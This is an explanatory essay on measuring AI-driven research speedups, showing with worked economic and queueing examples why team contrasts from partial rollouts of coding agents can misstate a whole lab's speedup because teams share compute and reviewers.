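# Partial rollouts of AI tools and the speedup of a whole AI lab

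## Two questions a speedup figure can answer

Companies that develop AI models increasingly use AI tools to do the research behind their next models. The most important of these tools are coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision. A company often gives a new tool to some teams before others. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one expert's remark that companies release technology in phases anyway, because they cannot give it to everybody at once. During such a partial rollout, the teams with the tools get more done, and the ratio of their output to the other teams' gives an apparent speedup from AI. It is harder to say whether the whole lab would speed up by that ratio if every team had the tools, because the teams share chips and the colleagues who check their work.

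### A lab of ten teams

Suppose a lab has ten equal teams that share a fixed stock of chips, the compute pool, which totals ten units. Each team starts with one unit and produces one research result a month, so the lab produces ten a month. The lab then gives AI tools to five teams. The treated share, p, is the fraction of teams that have the tools, here 0.5.

Suppose that a few months later each team with the tools produces 1.5 times as much as each team without them. This ratio, measured at the same time in the same lab, is the team contrast. The whole-lab effect is the lab's output if every team had the tools, divided by its output if none had them. The denominator is ten results a month, but nobody has observed the numerator yet.

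A team contrast of 1.5 can come out of very different labs:

| Lab | Each team with tools | Each team without tools | Team contrast | Lab output at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 10 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 15 |

In lab B the tools have shifted output from some teams to others and added nothing to the total. In lab C the teams without tools have gained as well, and the lab already produces 50% more with only half its teams equipped. Even the last column does not give the whole-lab effect, which depends on what happens when every team has the tools (p = 1).

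Which ratio matters depends on the decision. A manager with tools for one more team wants to know how much more that team would produce. The team contrast is a reasonable first guide, since equipping one more team changes little about the conditions in which the rest of the lab works. But the contrast leaves out the other nine teams' gains or losses, so a manager in lab B who relied on it would overrate the tools.

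Someone forecasting the lab's pace needs the whole-lab effect. *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure* (Yu, Airoldi and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem of a decision maker who can treat only a few people in a trial and must use the result to choose between full adoption and the status quo. Governments also have a stake in forecasts for AI labs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worry about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research until years of progress fit into months, and they want companies to report the pace of AI progress to governments and auditors. A government could not use a ratio between two groups of teams to work out how fast the company as a whole is moving.

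Published figures of the two kinds can look alike. In the pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, randomly assigned people to one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach what users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also assessed the AI company Anthropic as a whole. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. The 1.8 and the 2 are close more or less by coincidence, since the first compares people using different tools on a single task and the second compares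 a company with its own past. METR also credits AI, only tentatively, with about 80% of the company's acceleration.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also has a figure of the one-team kind. When asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's compute. This indicates what the agents are worth to a team, but not what would happen to OpenAI's output if every team made the trade at once.

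### When the two answers agree

Statisticians have a notation that shows what separates the two ratios. Number the teams from 1 to 10, and let W be a list of ten entries, with a 1 for each team that has the tools and a 0 for each team that does not. Write Y_i(W) for the output of team i when the lab assigns tools according to W. These are potential outcomes: there are 1,024 ways to hand tools to ten teams, so each team has 1,024 of them, and the lab observes one at a time. With **1** for the list in which every team has the tools and **0** for the list in which none has,

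whole-lab effect = [Y_1(**1**) + … + Y_10(**1**)] / [Y_1(**0**) + … + Y_10(**0**)]

team contrast = (average of Y_i(W) over teams with tools) / (average of Y_i(W) over teams without)

The team contrast compares different teams under the same mixed list W, whereas the whole-lab effect compares the same teams under two different lists, neither of which occurs in a partial rollout. In *Unbiased Estimation for Total Treatment Effect Under Interference Using Aggregated Dyadic Data*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) define the same all-against-none comparison as a difference, the average of Y_i(**1**) − Y_i(**0**), which statisticians call the total treatment effect.

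To get from one ratio to the other, experimenters usually assume that there is no interference. Interference means that one team's output depends on whether other teams have the tools. Without it, only the team's own entry in the list matters:

Y_i(W) = Y_i(W_i)

*Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2019) traces this assumption to the statistician David Cox in 1958 and its most common modern form to Donald Rubin in 1980. The assumption is demanding. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) uses the example of a cash-transfer programme, where the assumption would mean that a household's consumption depends on its own transfer and not on whether its neighbours received one.

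If the assumption holds for the example lab and every team produces y₁ with tools and y₀ without, the team contrast is y₁/y₀ no matter what share of teams has the tools. The whole-lab effect is 10y₁/10y₀, which is the same number, so the lab could learn the effect of a full rollout by equipping three teams, or seven. If the teams are unequal, the lab also has to choose at random who gets the tools. Otherwise the keenest or best-staffed teams may get them first, and the contrast will partly reflect those differences. Deng and colleagues note that the simple difference between the two groups' averages is an unbiased estimate of the total treatment effect under random assignment without interference, but interference biases it.

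Interference can affect a team in several ways. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried that people in AI trials would share strategies with colleagues in the other group, which is most likely in workplaces and labs. A capacity limit also creates interference, even if people never talk to each other, because everyone waits for the same capacity, as *Operational Dosage* (2024) points out for trials of services with limited staff.

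It can help to split the total effect into a direct effect and a spillover effect, as *Independent-Set Design of Experiments for Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects* (2023) does. Suppose team 1's output rises from 1 to 1.6 when it alone gets the tools. The direct effect is 0.6, and a trial that equips only team 1 would measure only this effect. If team 1's output then falls to 1.4 when the other nine teams get the tools, the spillover effect is −0.2 and the total effect for team 1 is 0.4. The spillover could just as well be positive.

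Sävje and colleagues prove that when interference is limited and the sample is large, standard methods still give a close estimate of a meaningful average effect, which is the typical effect of changing one unit's treatment in the experiment as run. Under the conditions they consider, no method reliably recovers the all-or-nothing effect of scaling the treatment up completely, however large the sample. Even the first result is of little help to a lab with one compute pool, where interference is unlikely to be limited because each of the ten teams can affect the other nine.

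### Partial and general equilibrium

Economists deal with the same problem by distinguishing partial from general equilibrium analysis. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, illustrates interference with an example in which treated fishermen bring in a significantly better yield than the rest. Suppose the treatment is a better net and all the boats work the same bay. For one fisherman, the value of the net is the extra fish he lands, given the fish in the bay, the market price and what the other boats are doing. This is a partial equilibrium analysis, which holds prices, queues and other people's behaviour fixed while one thing changes. If every boat gets the net, the bay holds fewer fish, the price drops, and some crews may give up or move elsewhere. A general equilibrium analysis lets prices, queues and other people's behaviour adjust to the change. It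 might show that the whole town gains far less than any single fisherman would have gained alone.

A lab may have no internal prices, but queues for chips and reviewers ration them much as prices would. The whole-lab effect is a general equilibrium quantity. The team contrast is a hybrid, because at p = 0.5 the lab has already adjusted to five teams having tools. Applying the resulting ratio to all ten teams assumes that the lab will not adjust any further.

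### What a lab needs to produce a result

How much the teams interfere depends on what they share when they do research. Suppose a researcher thinks a new way of filtering training data will improve models. She writes the code, which takes labour. If a coding agent writes some of it, that also takes inference compute, the part of the pool used to run the AI tools. She then trains a few small models with and without the filter, which takes experimental compute, the part of the pool used to run research experiments. Finally, colleagues review the code and results before the filter goes into a larger training run.

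Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model research effort as produced jointly by labour, experimental compute and inference compute. They cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, defined broadly as training that did not directly shape a released model. They found no data from any lab on spending on inference compute, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Because the starting share is unknown, the current share could be small or substantial.

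Review is easy to overlook because it uses few chips. *Queue & AI* (2026) distinguishes the speed of generating work from the speed of the whole workflow, and argues that generation does not limit output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that gains in coding productivity did not fully pass through to software output.

Leaving out inference compute and review at first makes the arithmetic simpler. A production function F(L, E) then gives a team's output from two inputs, labour L and experimental compute E. We choose units so that a team without tools has L = 1 and E = 1 and produces F(1, 1) = 1. If the tools multiply a team's effective research labour by g, the labour multiplier, then a team with tools and one unit of compute produces F(g, 1).

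We also assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. The whole lab then behaves like one team ten times the size, with F(10, 10) = 10. Real labs may do worse as they grow because, as Chan and colleagues note, additional researchers can duplicate each other's work.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. More exactly, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that σ is the same at every mix of inputs. The standard formula with that property is

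F(L, E) = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour. At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and its limit there is L^a · E^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is above 1, labour and compute replace each other fairly easily. When it is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits output.

If a team's effective labour doubles while its compute stays at one unit, and a = 0.5, output rises from 1 to about 1.46 when σ is 2, to 1.41 when σ is 1, and to 1.33 when σ is 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches fixed proportions, F(L, E) = min(L, E), and output stays at 1. Each experiment then needs a fixed amount of labour and a fixed amount of compute, so researchers who work twice as fast spend the time they save waiting for compute.

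A low σ alone does not make the two speedup figures differ. Suppose the lab reserves one unit of compute for each team. The team contrast is then F(g, 1)/F(1, 1), and the whole-lab effect is 10·F(g, 1) divided by 10·F(1, 1), which is the same ratio. With g = 2 and σ = 0.5, both are 1.33. The compute bottleneck reduces both figures equally, so a partial rollout would measure the whole-lab effect correctly.

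Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the true shape of this function, since it depends on how human and AI researchers differ. The formula is therefore best read as a way to make the arguments precise. A lab also has little reason to reserve a fixed share of compute for each team. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a developer divides labour and compute to get the most research out of them, which after a partial rollout may well mean moving compute between teams. Once teams can affect each other, the partial figure can be too high or too low. Those who think it is too high expect teams with tools to take compute and reviewers' time from teams without them, an advantage that disappears when every team has the tools. Those who think it is too low expect teams without tools to benefit from the code and findings of teams that have them, which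 narrows the measured difference between the teams. They also expect a lab that gives everyone the tools to add reviewers and chips.

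## The case that the figure is too high: teams compete for compute

Coding agents save researchers time, much of which they can spend preparing more experiments. If only half the teams have agents, their extra experiments run on chips that other teams would have used, so they pull ahead partly by getting a larger share of the lab's compute. That part of their lead would not carry over to a full rollout, because the teams cannot all increase their share.

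The argument holds only if the tools raise demand for chips and chips are scarce. There is some evidence for both. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year, and that August was the highest month since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with adoption of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI's available compute also grew significantly over the period, so the agents may explain only part of the rise. OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" for progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

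Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) offers older evidence for this, from March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One said that compute already held experiments back, because there was a backlog of tasks waiting to run. Researchers also said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so much faster coding would let teams run many more of them. The sample is small and drawn from the interviewers' own networks, and AI tools were far weaker in early 2024. But chips still seem to be scarce, since in July 2026 OpenAI described a compute-constrained world in which demand for models grows faster than capacity.

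### The example lab with one shared pool

Take the lab of ten equal teams and ten units of compute again, and suppose the tools double a team's effective labour, so g = 2. Let each team's output be

F(L, E) = √(L · E)

which is the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experimental compute. All the numbers for this lab are an original calculation for illustration. No lab has published measurements of this kind.

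The lab equips five teams and lets compute flow to wherever it adds most. To find where that is, we need the marginal product of compute, the extra output a team gets from a little more of it. For this function it is ½√(L/E). When every team has L = 1 and E = 1, the marginal product is 0.5 everywhere and the lab cannot gain by moving chips around. Once five teams have L = 2, their marginal product jumps to 0.71, so a chip adds more there than in a team without tools. The lab keeps moving chips until the two marginal products are equal:

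½√(2/E_with) = ½√(1/E_without), so E_with = 2 · E_without

Five teams of each kind share ten units, so each team with tools gets 1.33 units and each team without them gets 0.67. Their outputs are √(2 × 1.33) = 1.63 and √(1 × 0.67) = 0.82, so the team contrast is 2.0. The lab's average output per team is 1.22. If all ten teams had the tools, each would again have one unit and would produce √2 = 1.41.

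The contrast of 2.0 is the product of two equal factors. The tools alone raise a team's output by a factor of 1.41 at unchanged compute. Moving chips from teams without the tools to teams with them widens the ratio by another factor of 1.41, but this second effect disappears once every team has the tools. A manager who extrapolated from the contrast would therefore expect the lab's output to double, but it would rise by 41%.

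The same calculation at other treated shares shows how the rollout would unfold:

| Treated share (p) | Each team with tools | Each team without tools | Team contrast | Lab output per team | Shadow price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.91 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
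| 1 | 1.41 | – | – | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The shadow price of compute is the output the lab would gain from one more unit of it. It rises as the rollout spreads, because effective labour grows while the number of chips stays fixed. The first team to get the tools nearly doubles its output, from 1 to 1.91. The other nine lose about 0.05 each, so the lab gains only 0.49, a little more than half of the first team's gain. By the time the last team gets the tools, every team is producing well below 1.91. The contrast stays at 2.0 throughout, so it doesn't reflect any of these changes.

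Choosing the five teams at random does not remove this bias, because randomisation makes the two groups alike before the tools arrive, and the chips move between teams afterwards. A larger sample does not remove it either, because a lab with a thousand teams and a thousand units of compute would measure the same 2.0, only more precisely.

### Why the contrast equals the labour multiplier

The square root is convenient but the result does not depend on it. Suppose only that F has constant returns to scale, and that with labour fixed each additional unit of compute adds less than the one before. Constant returns let us take labour outside the function:

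F(L, E) = L · f(E/L), where f(x) = F(1, x)

Differentiating with respect to E gives a marginal product of compute of f′(E/L). It depends only on how much compute a team has per unit of effective labour. And because f′ falls as that ratio rises, two teams can have the same marginal product only if they have the same ratio. A lab that equalises the marginal product of compute therefore gives every team the same compute per unit of effective labour. Call this ratio x*. A team with tools then produces g · f(x*), and a team without them produces f(x*), so

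team contrast = g · f(x*) / f(x*) = g

at every treated share between 0 and 1.

The value of x* follows from the totals. The lab has one unit of compute per team and, on average, 1 + p(g − 1) units of effective labour per team, so x* = 1 / [1 + p(g − 1)]. Average output per team is F(1 + p(g − 1), 1), and comparing p = 1 with p = 0 gives

whole-lab effect = F(g, 1) / F(1, 1)

The function F, which determines how tightly compute limits research, appears in the whole-lab effect and has dropped out of the contrast. A lab could measure the contrast perfectly and learn nothing about its compute limit. With g = 2 and half the teams equipped, labs with very different elasticities of substitution (σ) would all report the same figure:

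| σ | Each team with tools | Each team without tools | Team contrast | Whole-lab effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

How far labour can replace compute in a real lab is disputed, and the available estimates range widely enough to matter here.

The bottom row is the extreme case, in which faster researchers only wait longer for chips. If the lab splits compute in proportion to effective labour, teams with tools get 1.33 units and teams without get 0.67, and each team's output equals its compute. Comparing the two groups, the tools appear to double output, but the lab produces ten results a month before, during and after the rollout. Lab B in the first table of the previous section is this case with g = 1.5.

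In this extreme case, many divisions of the chips give the same total of ten, so the marginal-product argument does not determine the split. The lab could leave one unit with each team and see no contrast. The earlier rows approach a split in proportion to labour as σ falls towards zero, and a queue would tend to produce the same split if teams requested chips in proportion to the work they could prepare.

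The interviews in Forethought's study suggest how far apart the two figures could be if AI became much more capable. The interviewers asked researchers to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour, and that there was enough extra compute to run the copies. The researchers guessed that AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. Suppose a company gave such copies to half its teams and let compute for experiments move freely between teams. Under constant returns, the team contrast would be 900.

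#### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The contrast exactly equals g because returns are constant. If teams have diminishing returns as they grow, perhaps because their experiments duplicate each other, the lab will shift less compute towards teams with tools. With exponents of 0.4 on both labour and compute, instead of 0.5, the contrast falls from 2.0 to 1.59 and the whole-lab effect from 1.41 to 1.32. The contrast then depends partly on the shape of F, but it still overstates the whole-lab effect.

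The gap also depends on what kind of research the teams do. In the Cobb-Douglas function, with weight a on labour, the whole-lab effect is g^a. The researchers in Forethought's study thought that writing the code accounts for most of the cost of small experiments, which suggests a high weight on labour for that work. With a = 0.8, the whole-lab effect is 1.74, fairly close to the contrast of 2.0. With a = 0.2, which might suit a team whose experiments are large training runs, it is 1.15. But a lab also needs large experiments. One researcher pointed out that some techniques work only at large scale, so small runs can miss them. Cheap small experiments may also produce more candidates for expensive large ones, which would move the competition for chips to a later stage.

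Better tools might also help a lab get more from its compute. Forethought's interviewees mentioned catching subtle bugs before a run, stopping unpromising experiments early and designing more informative ones, although they disagreed about how much this would help. Suppose the tools double effective labour and also make each unit of experimental compute as useful as 1.2 units were before. The whole-lab effect in the square-root lab rises from 1.41 to 1.55. The contrast also rises, to 2.4, because the equipped teams now get even more out of each chip and the lab sends them still more chips, so the gap between the two figures remains.

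OpenAI's survey of its own researchers allows a rough calculation with less arbitrary numbers. Researchers would trade a median of 30% of their team's compute for three months of coding agents or, in a separate question, a median of 40% of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as the full team without agents, then g × 0.6 = 1 and g is about 1.67. If it is also as productive with agents and 70% of its compute, then in the Cobb-Douglas function g^a × 0.7^(1−a) = 1, which gives a labour weight of about 0.41.

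With those values, a partial rollout in which compute moved freely would show a contrast of 1.67. The whole-lab effect would be 1.67^0.41, or about 1.23. I would not put much weight on either number, because the medians come from different questions and may not describe the same person, people are poor judges of such trades, and the calculation assumes σ = 1. Still, the same two medians are compatible with both the claim that AI makes a lab's teams two-thirds more productive and the claim that it makes the whole lab about a quarter more productive.

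### How the lab divides its chips

The argument depends on compute moving from one group of teams to the other. If every team instead has a fixed quota of one unit, the contrast and the whole-lab effect are both 1.41, with no bias. During the partial rollout, the quota slightly lowers average output per team, from 1.22 to 1.21, because chips no longer go where they add most. Ring-fencing compute, or reserving it for one group of teams, also gives a cleaner measurement by limiting this movement.

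Few labs would run on strict quotas by choice, and other rules can push the contrast either way. In the square-root lab it depends only on g and on how much compute a team with tools holds relative to a team without them:

| Allocation rule at p = 0.5 | Compute with tools relative to without | Each team with tools | Each team without tools | Team contrast | Whole-lab effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
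| Equal quotas | 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Chips go where they add most | 2 | 1.63 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| First come, first served, and tools triple requests | 3 | 1.73 | 0.71 | 2.45 | 1.41 |
| Managers favour teams without tools | ½ | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The last column stays the same because a full rollout makes the teams equal again, so any rule that treats equal teams equally gives each team one unit.

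A first-come queue can give the equipped teams more compute without anyone deciding that they should have it. If the queue is always full, each team's share of the chips is roughly its share of the chip-hours requested. An agent can submit jobs overnight, and it can submit ten variants of an experiment where a person would pick the best two, so requests may grow faster than useful work. In the table, requests triple while effective labour only doubles, and the contrast of 2.45 exceeds the labour multiplier of 2. After a full rollout, every team submits three times as many requests, the queue is three times as long, and each team gets the same compute as at the start.

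Priority rules are harder to predict. If a committee ranks projects by their expected value to the next model, regardless of who has agents, the two groups may hold similar amounts of compute and the contrast between them will be about right. If it ranks projects by recent results, teams with tools will rank higher because they have more results. A manager might also give extra compute to teams still waiting for tools. If teams with tools then have half as much compute as the others, a lab that could gain 41% from the tools would see no difference between its teams.

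Little is publicly known about which of these rules AI labs use to divide compute between teams. The researchers in Forethought's study disagreed about how well labs allocate resources. One view was that companies already optimise GPU use heavily, particularly for large experiments, and work hard to set priorities. One researcher instead thought that communication problems and conflicting incentives were serious, and that parts of a company worked on things of questionable value. The contrast should be close to g if allocation is close to optimal, but otherwise it could be almost anything.

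The best evidence that chips do move to other work comes from an unplanned test at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run that model in more secure environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The rise offset about 85% of the decline, so the total was largely unchanged. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had held about a quarter of these GPUs beforehand. OpenAI also mentions anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for the compute that the restrictions freed.

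OpenAI moved these chips between models and does not say whether they also changed teams, so the same researchers may have used them to train something else. The move was also a response to a restriction, not to some teams becoming more productive. Still, the episode suggests that OpenAI can put its research chips to a new use within about a week, which is fast compared with a rollout that lasts for months. If chips move between teams as easily as they moved between models, a fixed-quota lab is a poor description of OpenAI.

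How quickly a lab reallocates compute affects how the contrast changes over time. Suppose a lab sets compute budgets once a quarter. In the first weeks after five teams get tools, every team still has one unit of compute and the contrast is 1.41, which is the correct whole-lab figure. At the next budget round, the lab moves compute to the more productive teams, and the contrast rises to 2.0. Reallocation causes the whole rise in this example, since neither the tools nor the people have changed. In a real lab, people may also be learning to use the tools better, but a rising contrast is not enough to show that.

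### The agents' own use of the pool

So far the tools have used no compute. Suppose instead that the agents use 0.2 units of the pool for each team that has them. When one team has tools, its agents take 2% of the lab's ten units, which has little effect on any team. When all ten teams have them, the agents take 20%. Each team is left with 0.8 units for experiments and produces √(2 × 0.8) = 1.26, so the whole-lab effect falls from 1.41 to 1.26.

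The team contrast does not measure the compute lost to agents. At p = 0.5 the agents take one unit and leave nine. If the lab divides these nine as before, teams with tools hold 1.2 units and produce 1.55, the others hold 0.6 and produce 0.77, and the contrast is still 2.0. The loss reduces both groups' output in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the ratio. It would cancel out even if the agents in a full rollout used half the pool, which in this lab is enough to eliminate the speedup.

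Measuring the lab's total output during an early rollout is better but still misleading. With one team equipped, total output rises by 3.8%. Multiplying by ten gives 38%, but a full rollout would deliver only 26%, because each additional team's agents add demand for compute that is already scarcer.

The 100-fold growth in coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute shows how quickly AI tools can take up more of a lab's compute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July announcement that reported this growth, also stated that internal use of agent tokens, the units of text that models process and produce, had grown about 22-fold over the same six months. OpenAI added that such adoption metrics do not by themselves measure research progress. That caveat matters less for the compute argument, because adoption metrics also measure how much compute the tools use.

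OpenAI did not publish the share itself, but because it grew 100-fold and cannot exceed 100%, it must have started below 1%. If it started at 0.2%, coding inference had reached 20% of research compute by July, the level in the example. If it started at 0.01%, coding inference had reached only 1%, and the effect on experiments was still trivial. In either case, a trial at the start of those six months would have measured the tools when they used very little compute.

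The compute share grew much faster than the token figure, probably in part because the token figure covers the whole company and research was the heaviest adopter. OpenAI reported separately that median use among active users in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in legal. Newer models may also need more compute per token.

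Use kept rising after July. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices the company charges customers, and by October OpenAI put the figure at $2,400. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. These amounts don't show what the chips cost OpenAI or how many experiments the agents displaced. But median use rose fourfold in about two months, so a cost estimate from a summer trial would have been out of date by autumn.

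Teams may also use more agents than is good for the lab, because the team that starts an agent gets the benefit while the compute comes from a pool that all ten teams share. Suppose every team in the example has tools, and one of them doubles its agents' compute from 0.2 to 0.4 units, which raises its labour multiplier only slightly, from 2 to 2.2. If the lab still divides the remaining compute in proportion to effective labour, that team's output rises from 1.26 to 1.37. If all ten teams do the same, each has 0.6 units left for experiments and its output falls to 1.15, below the original 1.26. A comparison between heavy and light users inside this lab would still favour the heavy users.

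The agents may offset part of the compute they use. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes OpenAI as saying that its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped improve the software that serves models to customers, which cut serving costs by 20%. If the same saving applied to a lab's internal agents, their compute use in the example would drop from 0.2 units per team to 0.16, and the whole-lab effect would rise from 1.26 to 1.30.

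Quotas remove the bias only if they cover agents as well as experiments. If each team must run both its experiments and its agents on one unit, a team with tools has 0.8 units left for experiments and produces 1.26 times as much as a team without tools, which is the correct whole-lab figure. If the quota covers only experiments and the agents run on the common pool, the five equipped teams' agents use one unit of the pool and every team's quota shrinks to 0.9. The ratio between equipped and unequipped teams is then 1.41 again, and the lab would overestimate the effect of a full rollout even though every team had the same number of chips for its experiments.

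## The case that the figure is too high: reviewers run out of time

Teams in a lab share reviewers as well as chips, so extra work from teams with agents can delay other teams' work. If every team has agents, the reviewers may have more work than they can finish.

Several steps in research depend on people whom all the teams share. In code review, a colleague reads each change before it joins the shared codebase. Senior staff choose which large training runs to approve, because one run can occupy much of the compute pool for weeks. Safety staff test new models for dangerous capabilities and decide under what conditions researchers may run them. Somebody also has to merge successful changes into the main training run, which produces the lab's next model. Merging is hard to divide among many people, because each change alters the model that the next change has to work on. Nearly all the public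 data are about code review, which is probably the easiest of these steps to speed up.

### A single review queue

Suppose all ten teams send their work through one review queue, where an item might be a code change or a request to start a run. Each team submits an average of 0.7 items a day, so seven arrive each day, and the reviewers can handle ten a day. Like the compute example, this is an original calculation, and its numbers don't come from a real lab.

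The reviewers have time to spare on average, but items sometimes arrive in bunches and have to wait. If items arrive at random, review times vary exponentially and the reviewers work through the queue in order like a single server, the standard formula is

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (10 − 7) = 0.33 days

This covers both the wait and the review itself.

Now suppose one team gets tools that double its submissions to 1.4 items a day. Arrivals rise to 7.7 a day and the mean time rises to 1/(10 − 7.7) = 0.43 days, an increase of about 50 minutes in an eight-hour working day. The reviewers still finish everything, so the trial shows the team's output doubling with little added delay. After a full rollout, 14 items arrive each day but the reviewers finish only ten, so the queue keeps growing by four items a day. Finished work rises from seven items a day to ten, or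 1.43 times, and better tools would not raise it further.

| Treated share (p) | Items submitted per day | Mean time in the system | Items finished per day | Finished work relative to the start | Team contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 0.33 days | 7.0 | 1.00 | – |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 0.43 days | 7.7 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.1 | 1.1 days | 9.1 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 9.8 | 5 days | 9.8 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
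| 0.5 | 10.5 | grows without limit | 10.0 | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | grows without limit | 10.0 | 1.43 | – |

With half the teams equipped, seven of the 10.5 daily items come from teams with tools and 3.5 from the others. As with chips, a first-come queue serves each group in proportion to its requests, so the reviewers finish 6.67 items a day for the first group and 3.33 for the second. That is 1.33 per team with tools and 0.67 per team without, so the contrast is still 2.0. The contrast doesn't reflect the delay either, because both groups' items wait in the same queue.

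The lab's total output is also a poor guide. It rises by 40% once four teams have the tools, which is what a manager would expect if equipping all ten teams were going to double output. But equipping the fifth team adds only another 2%, and equipping the last five adds nothing. The waiting time is a better warning because it has already reached five days when four teams have the tools.

How much finished work can rise depends on how busy the lab's reviewers were to begin with. If they were busy 90% of the time, it can rise by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. At 70%, as in the example, the limit is 1.43. At 40% it is 2.5, and review would not hold this lab back. A shortage of chips can also limit the queue. In the square-root lab, it would hold a full rollout to 1.41 times the original work, or 9.9 items a day. The reviewers in the example could just handle that, though each item would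 take about ten days to get through review.

Suppose reviewers instead guarantee every team one review a day and give any unused reviews to teams that want more. At p = 0.5, teams without tools get all of their 0.7 items through, teams with tools get 1.3, and the contrast falls to 1.86. At p = 0.9 it falls to 1.48, close to the correct figure of 1.43. So the bias depends on how reviewers set priorities, much as it depends on how the lab divides its chips.

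### Trials with limited staff

Medical researchers have faced a related problem. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) models trials in which the treatment includes help from a limited number of staff. Its main example is Keheala, an organisation that supports tuberculosis patients in Kenya. Patients confirm by phone each day that they are keeping to their treatment, and a support worker contacts those who do not.

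In the model, each patient is either keeping to the treatment or not. A patient who lapses joins a queue for a support worker. Patients leave the queue when they resume treatment on their own or when a support worker reaches them and persuades them to resume. If the contact fails, the patient stays in the queue. Patients in the control group get no support and never join the queue. The measured effect is the extra share of time that patients in the treatment group spend keeping to their treatment.

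The effect depends on how many patients each support worker has to serve. Let r be the share of supported patients who would be in a lapse at any moment if a support worker were always free. N patients then need roughly r × N support workers. In the numerical example, r is 0.38, so five workers are enough for about 13 patients. Enrolling another patient hardly changes the effect until that number is reached. After that, patients have to wait, and in the approximation for large systems the five workers deliver a fixed total amount of help, shared among more patients. The effect is 0.14 (14 percentage points more time on treatment) with ten patients in the treatment group, and 0.07 with 25. An organisation that ran the smaller trial and then enrolled 25 patients without hiring more support workers would get half the benefit per patient that it expected.

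Congestion also undermines the usual advice to enrol more people when a trial is too small. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Enrolling more patients raises power by reducing random noise in the comparison, but once the staff are overloaded, it also shrinks the effect. In the paper's simulations, power first rises with enrolment and then falls. In one case, an experimenter runs a pilot with five support workers and ten patients in each group, and a standard calculation recommends 35 patients in each group. With the same five workers, the larger trial has less power than the pilot. A trial with 16 workers and 34 patients in each group reaches the intended 80% power.

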